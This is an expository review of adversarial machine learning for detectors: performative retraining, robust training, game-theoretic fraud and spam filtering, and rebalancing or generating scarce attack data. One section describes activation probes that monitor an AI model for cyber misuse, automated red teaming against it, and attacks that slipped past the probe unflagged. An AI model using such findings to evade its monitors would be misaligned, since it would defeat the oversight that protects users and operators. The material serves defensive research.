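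Attackers may not respond so smoothly. If a small threshold change starts catching a popular tool, every group using the tool may replace it at once. The theory also assumes that deploying the same model twice produces the same data, but attackers keep the techniques they developed against earlier detectors.

A team can easily check whether a detector is stable by retraining the detector on its own data and seeing whether it changes. Kehrenberg and colleagues explain that to confirm a detector is optimal, the team would need to know how every other detector would perform if deployed.

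Researchers have since extended the conditions under which retraining settles. Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024), in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, proved that training on data from earlier deployments as well as the latest one converges for a broader class of problems. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, considers outcomes that depend partly on a signal $f^*$ that the model can't influence. If the average outcome is $\alpha f^* + \beta f$ under model $f$, where $\beta$ is now the strength of the model's influence, then retraining with a penalty $\delta$ on large predictions gives

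$$f_{t+1} = \frac{\alpha f^* + \beta f_t}{1+\delta}$$

This converges to a multiple of $f^*$ whenever $|\beta| < 1+\delta$. With $\beta=-1.5$ and no penalty, the predictions swing ever more widely. With a penalty of 1, each swing is three-quarters the size of the last. So a large enough penalty can control even a strong response. However, the proof assumes that deployment never creates new kinds of cases, and an attacker with a new technique would create them.

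### Predicting the response from old data

Retraining lets attackers succeed while the team collects new data. Kirev, Baltadzhiev and Konstantinov (2025), in *PAC Learnability in the Presence of Performativity*, asked when a learner can find a good rule for the data after deployment from data collected before it. Their main case is a response that changes the probability of each outcome linearly:

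$$P_f(y=1\mid x) = a\,P(y=1\mid x) + b$$

The numbers $a$ and $b$ can depend on the rule's answer for $x$. For example, when a navigation app predicts that a road will be busy, drivers avoid it and it becomes less busy. If the learner knows these numbers, it can use the old data to calculate an unbiased estimate of any rule's deployed risk. Kirev and colleagues proved that every class that is learnable in the ordinary sense remains learnable under this kind of response.

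The result depends on knowing the response, which consists of four numbers, two for each answer. If the learner knows these numbers only to within ranges whose widths add up to 0.2, then for any learning method there is a situation in which it has at least a 50% chance of doing 5 percentage points worse than the best rule, however many examples it has.

They also cover responses that change the features, as evasion does, but under stricter conditions. No kind of case may become more than $M$ times as common, and the sampling error in their bound grows in proportion to $M$. In the two-sign example, attacks with only sign B become 20 times as common when attackers drop sign A, so $M$ must be at least 20. If every past attack had A, no finite $M$ would be large enough, because attacks with only B would be new.

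Another condition is that any change in how common a case is depends only on the rule's answer for that case. Evasion generally breaks this condition because attackers move from cases that raise alerts to cases that don't, so the number of attacks of an unflagged kind depends on what else the detector flags. The positive result therefore applies more naturally to navigation apps than to spam filters.

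### When the manipulation set is wrong

The main objection to robust training is that its guarantee covers only the manipulation set the engineer assumed. If the set is too small, attackers can use a manipulation outside it, and robust risk puts no limit on the damage. A set that is too large makes the detector defend against attacks that nobody would send, which leads to more mistakes on the attacks that attackers do send. In the extreme case where attackers can make an attack look like any message, they can evade every detector that leaves even one kind of message unflagged.

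*Adversarial training with restricted data manipulation* (Benfield, Coniglio and colleagues, 2025) shows how an unrestricted adversary can become unrealistic. In its example, a simple trained filter caught an email that told readers their account had been compromised and asked them to click to recover it. Rewording the email to say that the account was in danger got it past the filter. A string of random letters evaded the filter even more successfully, so an unrestricted adversary would prefer it, although no spammer could make money from it.

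One solution is to limit how far the adversary can move each message from a real one. A language model converts the messages to lists of numbers, and the altered message must have a minimum cosine similarity to the original. Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists point in the same direction. A reworded email had a similarity of 0.992 to the original and random letters had 0.735, so a minimum of 0.9 allows the reworded email and excludes the random letters.

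Engineers still have to choose the limit. Benfield and colleagues chose it by trying several values. They note that pairs of original and modified attacks would be the best guide, but a spam filter's operator rarely has a spammer's earlier drafts. Similarity is also an imperfect measure of whether an attack still works, since changing one character in a link can make the message useless.

Montasser's thesis also studies learners that don't know the manipulation set but can use a program that searches for successful attacks. Their robustness then depends on how well the program searches, because real attackers may find attacks that it misses.

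Even when the manipulation set is correct, robust training makes a detector less accurate if attackers don't use those manipulations, just as alerting on B does if nobody drops A. Robust training is therefore easiest to justify where attackers are likely to adapt to the detector and a missed attack does serious harm.

### What attacks are worth and why detectors might act at random

A manipulation set specifies which versions of an attack are possible, but attackers also care how much they gain from each. Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio, in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, criticise worst-case models as too pessimistic because these models assume the attacker only wants to hurt the defender. In their model, the attacker receives a reward that depends on the attack, minus a fixed penalty if the detector catches it. The defender loses whatever the attacker gains and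 also loses from false alarms.

At equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing strategy alone, the defender must choose at random among several thresholds on the attacker's reward. Attackers imitate normal behaviour, but only the kinds that bring them the most reward. Dritsoula and colleagues also found that their game has the same solutions as one in which the two sides' interests are strictly opposed, because attackers can't affect the defender's losses from false alarms. Worst-case reasoning can therefore still give the right answer if it accounts for what attacks are worth.

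Their attackers keep the reward even when caught, which is realistic for a malicious app that makes money before the store removes it. Roussillon and Loiseau consider this unreasonable for bank fraud, where a bank can stop the payment. Their own model lets the gain from an undetected attack and the loss from a detected one vary freely. It also allows for uncertainty about attackers' aims by including several types of attacker, each with its own gains and losses.

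Suppose an attack $v$ gains an attacker $u(v)$ if it gets through and costs $l(v)$ if the detector catches it. To keep the attacker's expected gain at or below $G$, the detector has to catch $v$ with probability at least

$$q(v) = \frac{u(v)-G}{u(v)+l(v)}$$

or zero if this is negative. With several types of attacker, the detector uses the highest of the probabilities that they require. The defender then chooses the values of $G$ that best balance losses to attackers against the cost of false alarms.

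Roussillon and Loiseau applied this to a public set of 284,807 card payments, 0.172% of them fraudulent. They replaced the recorded frauds with a fraudster who gains the amount of the payment if it goes through and loses nothing otherwise. The formula then simplifies to $q = 1 - G/\text{amount}$. When blocking a genuine payment cost the bank 0.6% of its value, the best strategy flagged about 90% of €700 payments, so $G$ was about €70. The same strategy would flag half of €140 payments and none below €70. A fraudster would expect to gain about €70 from any payment above that amount.

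A fixed cutoff would have to flag more payments to limit fraudsters' gain equally. With a cutoff of €500, fraudsters would send €499. To hold their gain to €70, the bank would have to flag every payment above €70, including the half of €140 payments that the random strategy lets through. Because the example uses only the amount, the random strategy would also flag 90% of genuine €700 payments. Roussillon and Loiseau intended the example as an illustration, not a usable fraud detector.

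The method has an advantage when attacks are scarce, because it needs attack examples only to estimate how common each type of attacker is. It predicts what attackers will do from their gains and losses. A team therefore has to know those gains and losses, and a wrong estimate can do as much harm as a wrong manipulation set.

Randomising the classifier can also help by hiding information from the attacker. *Randomized Prediction Games for Adversarial Machine Learning* (Rota Bulò, Biggio and colleagues, 2016) points out that an attacker who doesn't know the exact classifier has to change an attack more to have the same chance of success. In the paper's tests on spam and malicious PDF files, randomised classifiers gave a better trade-off between detection and false alarms than earlier secure classifiers, even for attacks that differed from those assumed in training.

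Attackers can defeat a randomized detector by retrying if failed attempts have no consequences. Suppose each attempt has a 90% chance of raising an alert and the bank makes a new random choice every time. A fraudster who submits the same payment 22 times then has about a 90% chance of getting at least one through. The bank can stop retries on a card by blocking it after the first alert, but a fraudster with many stolen cards can keep trying.

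## Experiments with rebalanced, synthetic and missing attack data

Robust and standard training both start from real attacks, so a shortage of attacks limits them both. Engineers try to get around the shortage by giving more weight in training to the attacks they have, generating synthetic attacks, staging new attacks, or training only on normal behaviour.

### What each remedy adds

Undersampling discards benign cases until the classes are closer in size. This makes training faster, but it loses information about benign activity and adds none about attacks. Oversampling copies attack cases, which adds no more information than a class weight does. A flexible model may also memorise the copied cases instead of learning what the attacks have in common.

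Chawla, Bowyer and colleagues (2002), in *SMOTE*, proposed creating new examples of the rare class by interpolation. For a known attack $x_i$, SMOTE picks another attack $x_j$ from its nearest neighbours, usually the nearest five, and adds a point on the line between the two:

$$x_{\text{new}} = x_i + \lambda\,(x_j - x_i)$$

where $\lambda$ is a random number between 0 and 1. Suppose one attack sends 40 MB in 10 minutes and its neighbour sends 60 MB in 20 minutes. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the artificial attack sends 50 MB in 15 minutes.

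SMOTE creates new points between known attacks, which helps if such points usually represent attacks too. When attacks are scarce, though, an attack's nearest neighbour may be of a different kind. If one attack sends 100 MB in 2 minutes and the other sends 2 MB in 100 minutes, the point halfway between them represents 51 MB sent in 51 minutes, which may describe an ordinary file transfer. SMOTE can also produce impossible cases, such as a file with a value halfway between requesting a permission and not requesting it. And because every new point lies between two known attacks, none can represent an attack unlike any in the sample.

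Focal loss changes how much each case counts, according to how well the model already handles it. If $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct class, the loss is

$$-(1-p)^{\gamma}\log p$$

With $\gamma = 0$, focal loss is the ordinary logarithmic loss. With the usual $\gamma = 2$, a million benign cases that the model gets right with 99.9% confidence add only 0.001 to the total loss, instead of 1,000. An attack to which the model gives a probability of 20% adds about 1, so the easy benign cases no longer outweigh it. However, a mislabelled case also looks like a hard case, so focal loss gives labelling errors more influence.

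Generative models learn the distribution of the known attacks and draw new ones from it. They can capture more complicated patterns than interpolation along a straight line between two known attacks. But if a generator is trained only on the same 50 attacks as the detector, its output depends on those attacks, random numbers and the assumptions in its design. Good assumptions can help a detector make better use of the attacks it has, but they can't reveal a kind of attack that nobody recorded. A language model trained on other data may add some outside knowledge.

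### Rebalancing compared with a tuned threshold

*To SMOTE, or not to SMOTE?* (Elor and Averbuch-Elor, 2022) tested copying rare examples, SMOTE and three SMOTE variants on 73 data sets with seven types of classifier. Balancing helped the weaker classifiers. With SMOTE, the average AUROC of a simple neural network rose from 0.67 to 0.80, and that of a decision tree rose from 0.79 to 0.81. But CatBoost, which combines many decision trees and was the strongest classifier tested, scored 0.889 without SMOTE and 0.887 with it. Even without balancing, CatBoost beat all the weaker classifiers trained on balanced data.

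Much of the apparent benefit of balancing the training data comes from leaving the alert threshold at 50%. At that threshold, CatBoost's average F1 rose from 0.44 to 0.53 with SMOTE. Copying the rare cases worked about as well, and so did leaving the training data unchanged and tuning the threshold on separate data. Tuning the threshold requires training the model only once.

Earlier studies were more favourable to SMOTE. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest, in which Kovács tested 85 oversampling methods on 104 data sets in 2019. SMOTE raised average AUROC for every classifier, for example from 0.857 to 0.900 for a support vector machine. But Kovács included no strong tree ensembles, class weights or tuned thresholds. According to Elor and Averbuch-Elor, Kovács also chose the settings of each oversampling method using the test results.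 When they did the same, SMOTE and its variants seemed to improve all seven classifiers, but the improvement disappeared for the two strongest when they chose the settings on separate data.

This way of choosing settings is common. Intharah and colleagues found it in 35 of the 71 empirical studies they audited. Of 69 studies that proposed a new method, 68 concluded that it was the best overall. In Intharah and colleagues' own benchmark, SMOTE beat unmodified training in 84% of comparisons by G-mean, which combines recall with the share of benign cases that raise no alert. It did better in 50% of comparisons by AUROC and 34% by AUPRC. G-mean depends on the threshold, and balancing effectively lowers the threshold. AUROC and AUPRC depend only on the ranking, so these results suggest that SMOTE usually doesn't improve the ranking.

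Balancing also distorts the predicted probabilities. Intharah and colleagues report that van den Goorbergh and colleagues showed this in 2022 for logistic regression. Undersampling, copying and SMOTE all made the model greatly overestimate the rare class's probability. None raised AUROC, and lowering the threshold would have improved recall at least as much. *Tipping the Balance* (2026), which re-evaluated a range of medical prediction tasks, also found that resampling often made probabilities less accurate without improving the ranking.

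Researchers disagree about how serious the distortion is. In five data sets, Liu found that SMOTE increased the average gap between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies by only 0.009, and that recalibrating the model afterwards corrected the distortion. But Intharah and colleagues cite simulations by Carriero and colleagues in which recalibration did not always work. Recalibration also requires real attacks, which are scarce. A team that sets its threshold by the false-positive rate can ignore the problem.

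Running SMOTE before setting aside test data can also make oversampling look better than it is, because some artificial attacks in the training set will be near-copies of test attacks. Intharah and colleagues estimate that 37% of published applications make this mistake. They also cite a review of more than 20 studies of premature birth, whose near-perfect scores collapsed when the reviewers split the data before oversampling.

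These studies are good evidence for starting with a strong classifier and a tuned threshold. They are weaker evidence about very rare attacks, because the usual benchmarks have about 2 to 130 common cases for every rare one, while a bank or an AI service can have thousands.

### Rebalancing detectors of vulnerable code

Guo, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study of the Imbalance Issue in Software Vulnerability Detection*, tested seven remedies for class imbalance on two models, CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT, using nine data sets. The models read a C function and judge whether it contains a security flaw. Flaws differ from attacks but are similarly rare. One in 500 functions written by experienced developers may be vulnerable.

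With no remedy for the imbalance, CodeBERT classified 99.8% of functions from Asterisk, a telephone program, correctly but found only 44% of the vulnerable ones. Undersampling made the results worse, and neither model found any vulnerable functions in the three most imbalanced data sets. Only 56 of Asterisk's 17,126 functions were vulnerable, so a balanced training set would have had about 90 functions.

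The best remedy depended on the measure. Focal loss usually gave the highest precision, often with low recall. Two forms of class weighting gave the highest recall but more false alarms. One averages the loss over each class separately, and the other gives each additional example of a class less weight, so that a million benign functions count as about 10,000. Copying vulnerable functions gave the best F1 in most cases.

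The rankings are uncertain because four data sets had only five to nine vulnerable functions in the test set, so one extra detection raised recall by 11 to 20 percentage points. On Asterisk, copying increased CodeBERT's detections from four to six of the nine vulnerable functions. GraphCodeBERT still found four, and its precision fell from 100% to 44%.

Tuning the threshold often failed badly, in contrast to the results of Elor and Averbuch-Elor. On several data sets, the tuned model found no vulnerable functions. Guo and colleagues attribute this to differences between the validation and test data, but a problem with how they chose the threshold seems more likely, because they had split the data at random and one of the failures was on a data set with thousands of vulnerable functions.

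Their clearest evidence about missing data comes from Pidgin, a messaging program. One type of flaw appeared in the test set but not in the training or validation sets. CodeBERT missed it without any remedy, and still missed it when they copied known vulnerable functions, generated renamed versions of them, tuned the threshold or weighted the classes.

### Generated attacks in seven security tasks

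Kanchi and colleagues tested whether generated data could improve existing security classifiers. For each of seven tasks, they generated examples of the smaller classes until every class was as large as the biggest, then retrained the original classifier. They compared six existing generators, two versions of their own Nimai generator, and two older methods, including SMOTE. The table shows relative changes in F-score for six tasks, averaged over ten runs. "No clear change" means the variation between runs was at least as large as the average change.

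| Task | F-score with real data only | Change with SMOTE | Change with the best generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding networks that hijack internet routes | 60.5% | +12.6% | +32.6% |
| Detecting hidden cryptocurrency mining | 74.2% | +14.2% | +17.4% |
| Sorting malware into families | 84.0% | No clear change | +14.3% |
| Detecting malware traffic on the Tor network | 43.9% | No clear change | +16.4% |
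| Classifying web cookies by purpose | 71.9% | +2.2% | No clear gain |
| Identifying operating systems from traffic | 75.5% | No clear change | No clear gain |

The largest gain was on the smallest training set, which had 17 hijackers and 163 other networks. Nimai raised the F-score from 60.5% to about 80% by generating new examples close to each known one. This suggests that a generator with suitable assumptions can help more than SMOTE when the sample is very small.

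But the last column overstates what a security team could expect, because it shows whichever generator did best on the test data. REaLTabFormer, the generator that helped with Tor traffic, reduced the F-score for hijackers by 15%. Both versions of Nimai reduced the score for Tor traffic. Five of the six existing generators failed completely on at least one task. On the cryptocurrency task, one produced only benign examples, and another would have needed an estimated 5,714 hours for a single pass through the training data. Kanchi and colleagues also didn't compare the generators with a tuned threshold or class weights, so a method that needs less computation might have produced some of the same gains.

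Generated data helped least where the classes overlapped or the labels were unreliable. In the cookie data, 3,707 training examples had the same features as an example with a different label. A generator can't resolve these contradictions and may multiply them. To check this explanation, Kanchi and colleagues mislabelled 20% of one class in the hijacking data. Generators that had improved the detector then reduced its F-score by up to 37%.

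In the seventh task, they trained a malware classifier on one month of files and tested it on the next 12 months. Generated data improved the results in eight of those months. In the sixth month, the F-score was 34% with real data only and 43% with data generated from the first month's files. It reached 54% when they also labelled up to 64 recent files and generated variations of them. The recent files contained information about how malware had changed since the first month.

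### New labels and synthetic attacks

Gupta, Liu and colleagues (2025) combined new labels with generated attacks on a larger scale in *Generative Active Adaptation for Drifting and Imbalanced Network Intrusion Detection*. They trained a neural network on CIC-IDS 2017, a collection of staged attacks and normal traffic, and tested it on the 2018 version. Overall F1 fell from 0.99 on the 2017 data to about 0.6 on the 2018 data.

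The method fits one statistical model to the old traffic and another to the new. It selects traffic that is common in the new data but would have been unusual in the old, and a person labels it. A generator then produces more examples of the rare attack types. In the main test, people labeled only 1% of the new traffic.

| F1 on 2018 data | No new labels | New labels | New labels and synthetic attacks | Most new data labelled |
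|---|---|---|---|---|
| All traffic | 0.61 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Infiltration | 0.00 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| FTP-BruteForce | 0.00 | 0.51 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| DoS Slowhttptest | 0.00 | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.62 |

New labels account for about 21 of the 25 percentage points gained overall, and synthetic attacks for about four. Gupta and colleagues also give the improvement for Infiltration as 0.001 to 0.30. The 2017 data had only 36 examples of this attack, and the selection method found another 153 in the new traffic, which gave the detector about five times as many real examples. Synthetic data mattered more for FTP-BruteForce, where it raised F1 from 0.51 to 0.71.

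The adapted detector would still be impractical on most networks. Its false-positive rate was 24.5%, so if one connection in 1,000 were an attack, fewer than 1 in 200 alerts would be real. The F1 score doesn't reflect this problem because about three-quarters of the 2018 test data were attacks. Gupta and colleagues excluded drift caused by attackers trying to evade the detector. The two years differed mainly because the staged 2018 network was much larger and included some new attack variants.

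### A misuse detector trained on a million examples

An organisation with enough money can stage many attacks instead of augmenting a small sample. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026), Alfano, Stein and colleagues at the AI company Reflection AI trained a small detector, called a probe, to recognise when someone was using the company's Beam model for cyberattacks. The probe reads Beam's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text, and updates a harm score at every token (a word or part of a word).

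The training data contain 1,041,072 labelled chunks, about 234,000 of them harmful. Each chunk is a distinct request, action or explanation within a session. More than half of the 52,387 sessions come from deployment, and about a third come from automated red teaming, in which one AI agent tries to get another to do something harmful. Outside vendors supplied the rest. Unlike SMOTE, red teaming can add new information, because it records how a real model responds to new attempts at misuse. Alfano and colleagues found that the probe was still improving at a million chunks.

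Staged sessions were easier to classify than those from deployment. At a strict threshold, the probe caught 92% of the harmful sessions from red teaming but only 73% from deployment. A test of only staged misuse would therefore have overstated the probe's recall.

The probe detected 93.1% of harmful chunks, while a monitor that used the Kimi K3 language model to read the text detected 72.7%. Alfano and colleagues had set both thresholds to flag at most 5% of benign sessions in a validation set. With a limit of 1%, detection fell to 65.0% for the probe and 27.7% for the monitor.

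The probe outperformed Kimi K3 mainly at locating the harmful part of a session. At the 5% setting, the probe flagged 94.1% of harmful sessions and Kimi K3 flagged 92.6%, with similar false-positive rates. An operator who only wants to know which sessions to review would gain little accuracy from the probe, though it is much cheaper to run. Part of the probe's advantage may also come from the labels, because one AI judge labelled both the training and the test data. The probe was trained on a million examples of that judge's decisions, while Kimi K3 had only a written policy.

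A 5% limit on false positives allows a very large number of false alerts when misuse is rare. In the test data, 45% of sessions contained harmful chunks, so about 93% of flagged sessions were harmful. The next table shows what precision would be if misuse occurred in 1 session in 1,000. For each threshold, it uses two measured false-positive rates, one from the deliberately difficult benign test sessions and one from 3,217 ordinary coding sessions.

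| Threshold setting | Benign sessions | False-positive rate | Recall | Precision at 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Difficult | 5.44% | 94.1% | 1.7% |
| 5% | Ordinary coding | 0.56% | 94.1% | 14% |
| 1% | Difficult | 0.98% | 80.2% | 7.6% |
| 1% | Ordinary coding | 0.09% | 80.2% | 47% |

In a million sessions like the difficult ones, the 5% setting would catch 940 of the 1,000 harmful sessions and raise about 54,000 false alerts. That might be acceptable in the first stage of a cascade. The last row is more encouraging but is based on only three false alerts. All four rows depend on recall being the same in real traffic.

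Alfano and colleagues also replayed successful attacks that Shade, a red-teaming agent from the security company Gray Swan, had found against Beam. Without the probe, 8.27% of Shade's attempts had succeeded. With the probe at its 5% setting, 0.56% both succeeded and went unflagged. However, Shade had adapted its attacks to Beam's original safeguards, without feedback from the probe. The test therefore measures recall on attacks from before the probe existed, which is closer to expected risk than to deployed risk.

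Some attacks got past the probe even though the attackers had not adapted to it. For 16 of 88 harmful tasks, at least one recorded attack succeeded without raising an alert, which would be enough for an attacker who could try many times. Before Alfano and colleagues added the probe, the number was 77.

### Training without attacks

Anomaly detection avoids the shortage of attack examples by modelling only normal behaviour, but it also gives up information about what attacks look like. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a case $x$ is an attack are

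$$\frac{P(\text{attack}\mid x)}{P(\text{benign}\mid x)} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\times\frac{p(x\mid\text{attack})}{p(x\mid\text{benign})}$$

where $\pi$ is the prevalence. An anomaly detector estimates only $p(x\mid\text{benign})$, how common the case is among benign ones. Ranking cases by rarity alone gives the right order only if attacks are spread evenly over every possible combination of features.

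Suppose large night-time backups and transfers to an unfamiliar country each make up 1 in 10,000 benign sessions. An anomaly detector gives both the same score. If 30% of attacks involve a transfer to an unfamiliar country and none involve a backup, only the transfers should trigger an alert. Even 20 labelled attacks would probably reveal the difference, since about six of them would involve such transfers.

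In *Outside the Closed World*, Sommer and Paxson (2010) made the best-known case against relying on anomaly detection. They argued that organisations rarely used machine learning to detect intrusions, despite extensive research and its success in many other fields, because finding attacks is a fundamentally different task. Machine learning is good at recognising things similar to its training examples, but an anomaly detector has to recognise things unlike them. Network traffic is also so varied that new but harmless activity appears all the time.

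Sommer and Paxson also describe a "semantic gap" between an anomaly and an explanation that an operator can use. A detector may correctly report that a computer has contacted an unusual number of others, but the analyst still has to find out whether an intruder or a new backup program is responsible. The serious consequences of errors make this worse. A shop that recommends the wrong book loses very little, but a false intrusion alert takes up an analyst's time and a missed intrusion can be a disaster.

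They did not conclude that security teams should avoid machine learning. According to lecture notes from Stanford University, they recommended looking for a narrower range of activity, preferring classification to outlier detection, and understanding what a detector can find and why. They also suggested using machine learning to discover useful features, then building a conventional detector from them. The misuse classifiers that AI companies now use mostly fit this advice, because they look for specific kinds of harm and learn from labelled examples.

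A shortage of varied benign data can also weaken anomaly detectors. Huang and colleagues studied detectors that learn from provenance graphs, which record how programs, files and network connections on a computer interact. In six public data sets, one type of event made up more than half of all events, and sometimes more than 80%.

To address this, Huang and colleagues generated more varied activity. One model produced the structure of each graph, and a language model filled in details such as file names and commands. When they added these graphs to the training data of four detectors, balanced accuracy (the average of recall and the share of benign cases that raise no alert) rose by 0.38 in the best case. They assumed that attackers would not try to evade the detector, but a detector that accepts a wider range of behaviour as normal gives attackers more kinds of behaviour to imitate.

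## Experiments with spam filters trained against a simulated spammer

Since 2004, spam researchers have simulated spammers and trained filters on the messages those spammers would send. The aim is to prepare a filter for attackers who respond to it, which rebalancing and generated data don't do. Spam suits these experiments because large collections of it are public and spammers change their methods quickly.

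### The cheapest disguise

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) treats filtering as a game between an email provider and a spammer. The provider gains 1 point for each message it classifies correctly and loses 1 for each spam message it lets through. It loses 10, 100 or 1,000 points for each legitimate message it blocks, depending on the experiment. The spammer gains 20 points for each spam message that gets through, minus a penalty for disguising it. In the simplest version, the spammer can disguise a message only by adding words, with a penalty of 1 point per word.

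The provider starts with naive Bayes, a standard filter that counts each word as separate evidence. For a message $x$ with features $x_i$, it adds up log odds:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{spam}\mid x)}{P(\text{legit}\mid x)} = \log\frac{P(\text{spam})}{P(\text{legit})} + \sum_i \log\frac{P(x_i\mid\text{spam})}{P(x_i\mid\text{legit})}$$

With a penalty of 10, the provider does best to block a message when the odds that it is spam exceed $(1+10)/(1+1) = 5.5$.

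To get a blocked message through, the spammer has to lower the message's odds of being spam to that threshold. Each possible change lowers the log odds by some amount and has a cost, and the spammer looks for the set of changes that reaches the threshold at the lowest total cost. This is a version of the knapsack problem, which is hard to solve exactly, but rounding the log odds makes it manageable. When every added word costs the same, the spammer adds the words most typical of legitimate mail until the message gets through. The spammer leaves a message unchanged if it already gets through or if disguising it would cost more than the spammer would gain.

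The provider then works out what spam will look like after this response. If $A(x)$ is the version that the spammer sends in place of $x$, the new probability of a message $x'$ among spam is

$$P_A(x'\mid\text{spam}) = \sum_{x:\,A(x)=x'} P(x\mid\text{spam})$$

Legitimate senders don't change anything, so the other probabilities stay the same.

For example, suppose there is one spam message for every five legitimate ones, and a certain wording makes up 10% of spam and 0.1% of legitimate mail. The odds that a message with this wording is spam are 20 to 1, so naive Bayes blocks it. Now suppose the spammer adds a word found in half of legitimate messages but only about 1% of spam. The padded wording originally made up 0.1% of spam and 0.1% of legitimate mail, so the odds that it is spam are only 1 to 5, and it gets through. Once the spammer pads every copy, the padded wording makes up 10.1% of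 spam. The odds rise to about 20 to 1, and the new filter blocks it. But the new filter lets the original wording through, because it calculates that no spam uses that wording anymore.

### Results on a linguistics mailing list

Dalvi and colleagues tested this on Ling-Spam, which has 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages sent to the list. The table shows the errors when blocking a legitimate message carries a penalty of 10. The "adversary-aware" filter is the one with recalculated probabilities.

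| Spammer's response | Filter | Spam missed | Legitimate mail blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Naive Bayes | 94 | 2 |
| Add words | Naive Bayes | 481 | 2 |
| Add words | Adversary-aware | 93 | 0 |
| Add words, paying by length | Naive Bayes | 477 | 2 |
| Add words, paying by length | Adversary-aware | 94 | 0 |
| Swap words for synonyms | Naive Bayes | 408 | 2 |
| Swap words for synonyms | Adversary-aware | 164 | 1 |

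By adding words, the simulated spammer cut the recall of naive Bayes from 80% to zero. The provider's average payoff per message fell only from 0.93 to 0.66, because five-sixths of the messages were legitimate. The adversary-aware filter brought recall back to 81%. Most of the 93 messages it missed were probably ones that naive Bayes had missed even before words were added, since the spammer had no reason to alter those. The new filter also stopped blocking the two legitimate messages that had looked like undisguised spam, because the simulated spammer no longer sent any spam like that.

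This is a best case for the adversary-aware filter, because the simulated spammer used exactly the costs and procedure the provider had assumed. The spammer also attacked the original naive Bayes filter, not its replacement. A spammer who knew about the replacement could go back to sending undisguised spam.

Dalvi and colleagues also continued the game for several rounds. In each round, the spammer fits a naive Bayes model to the current filter's decisions and adds the words that the model rates most typical of legitimate mail. Once those words are common in spam, they no longer help it pass the filter, so the spammer drops them. They then become useful again, much like sign A in the two-sign example. The provider's payoff therefore kept alternating between two values, although the adversary-aware filter beat naive Bayes in every round.

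A Nash equilibrium, where neither side gains by changing strategy alone, would be a natural stopping point. Dalvi and colleagues proved that one exists when every change to a message either costs 1 or is impossible, but they left the general case open. Searching for an equilibrium is usually impractical because $n$ yes-or-no features allow $2^{2^n}$ possible filters. The two signs in the earlier example allow 16 filters, and five signs would allow more than four billion.

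### Choosing a filter before the spammer responds

In the 2004 model, the spammer responds to the old filter. Brückner and Scheffer (2011), in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, looked for a filter that does well after the sender has responded to that same filter. In a Stackelberg game, a leader moves first and a follower responds after seeing the move. Here the provider commits to a filter with weights $w$, and the sender changes each message $x_i$ to $\dot x_i$. If all $n$ messages count equally, the sender minimises

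$$L_{\text{sender}}(w,\dot X) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(w\cdot\dot x_i) + \frac{\rho}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert\dot x_i-x_i\rVert^2$$

The first term is the sender's loss from high spam scores. The second is the cost of changing the messages, and a larger $\rho$ makes changes more expensive. The provider has to solve an optimisation problem that contains the sender's:

$$\min_w\;\max_{\dot X\in S(w)} L_{\text{provider}}(w,\dot X), \qquad S(w)=\arg\min_{\dot X} L_{\text{sender}}(w,\dot X)$$

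For each filter it considers, the provider must work out the sender's best response. If several responses are equally good for the sender, the provider assumes the one that harms the filter most. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe Stackelberg games as a special case of performative prediction, so the provider minimises deployed risk using a calculated response rather than an observed one.

Two-level problems like this are hard to solve even when they are entirely linear. Brückner and Scheffer simplified theirs by assuming that the sender's loss is convex, or bowl-shaped, and that the features can take any value. The sender then has a single best response to each filter, which they could write into the provider's problem as an equation. Standard solvers can efficiently find a local optimum, but it may not be the best solution overall. *Low-Complexity Algorithm for Stackelberg Prediction Games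 with Global Optimality* (2026) addresses a version of the problem in which the provider minimises squared error.

In the simplest case, the sender's loss is the spam score itself. The best response is then $\dot x = x - w/\rho$, which lowers every message's score by the same amount, $\kappa = \lVert w\rVert^2/\rho$. An ordinary support vector machine (SVM) looks for weights that give spam a score of at least 1 and legitimate mail a score of at most −1, with a penalty for exceptions. To achieve this after the response, the scores beforehand have to satisfy

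$$w\cdot x \ge 1+\kappa \;\text{ for spam}, \qquad w\cdot x \le -(1-\kappa)\;\text{ for legitimate mail}$$

The margin is therefore wider for spam and narrower for legitimate mail. With $\kappa=0.5$, spam must score at least 1.5 and legitimate mail at most −0.5. As changes become harder to make, $\kappa$ shrinks towards zero and the filter becomes an ordinary SVM.

A wider margin for spam has much the same effect as a lower threshold. If the score included a constant that training could set freely, the constant would absorb $\kappa$, and the result would be an ordinary SVM with its threshold lowered by exactly $\kappa$. Some of this filter's benefit may therefore come from blocking more mail rather than from relying on better features.

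The linear model also unrealistically changes legitimate mail as much as spam, because it treats all senders as one player. Brückner and Scheffer's other main version uses the loss $\log(1+e^z)$ for a message with score $z$. This loss is close to zero for messages that the filter already scores as clearly legitimate, so the sender has little reason to change them. With $\rho=4$, this model added or deleted an average of about 32 words per spam message and 3 per legitimate one.

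### Simultaneous moves and worst cases

Brückner and Scheffer, in *Nash Equilibria of Static Prediction Games* (2009), earlier assumed that the spammer and the email provider choose at the same time. Under this assumption, the provider trains the filter that belongs to a Nash equilibrium. This is safe only if there is a single equilibrium, because if the two sides aim for different equilibria, both can do arbitrarily badly.

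Kanzow later found a flaw in the 2009 proof that the equilibrium is unique. *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems* (Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer, 2012) proved uniqueness under stricter conditions. For its two filters, with all messages counting equally, the equilibrium is unique whenever $\rho$ times the provider's own penalty on large weights is greater than 1. In experiments, repeated runs still reached the same equilibrium when this product was as low as a quarter, but not always when it was much lower.

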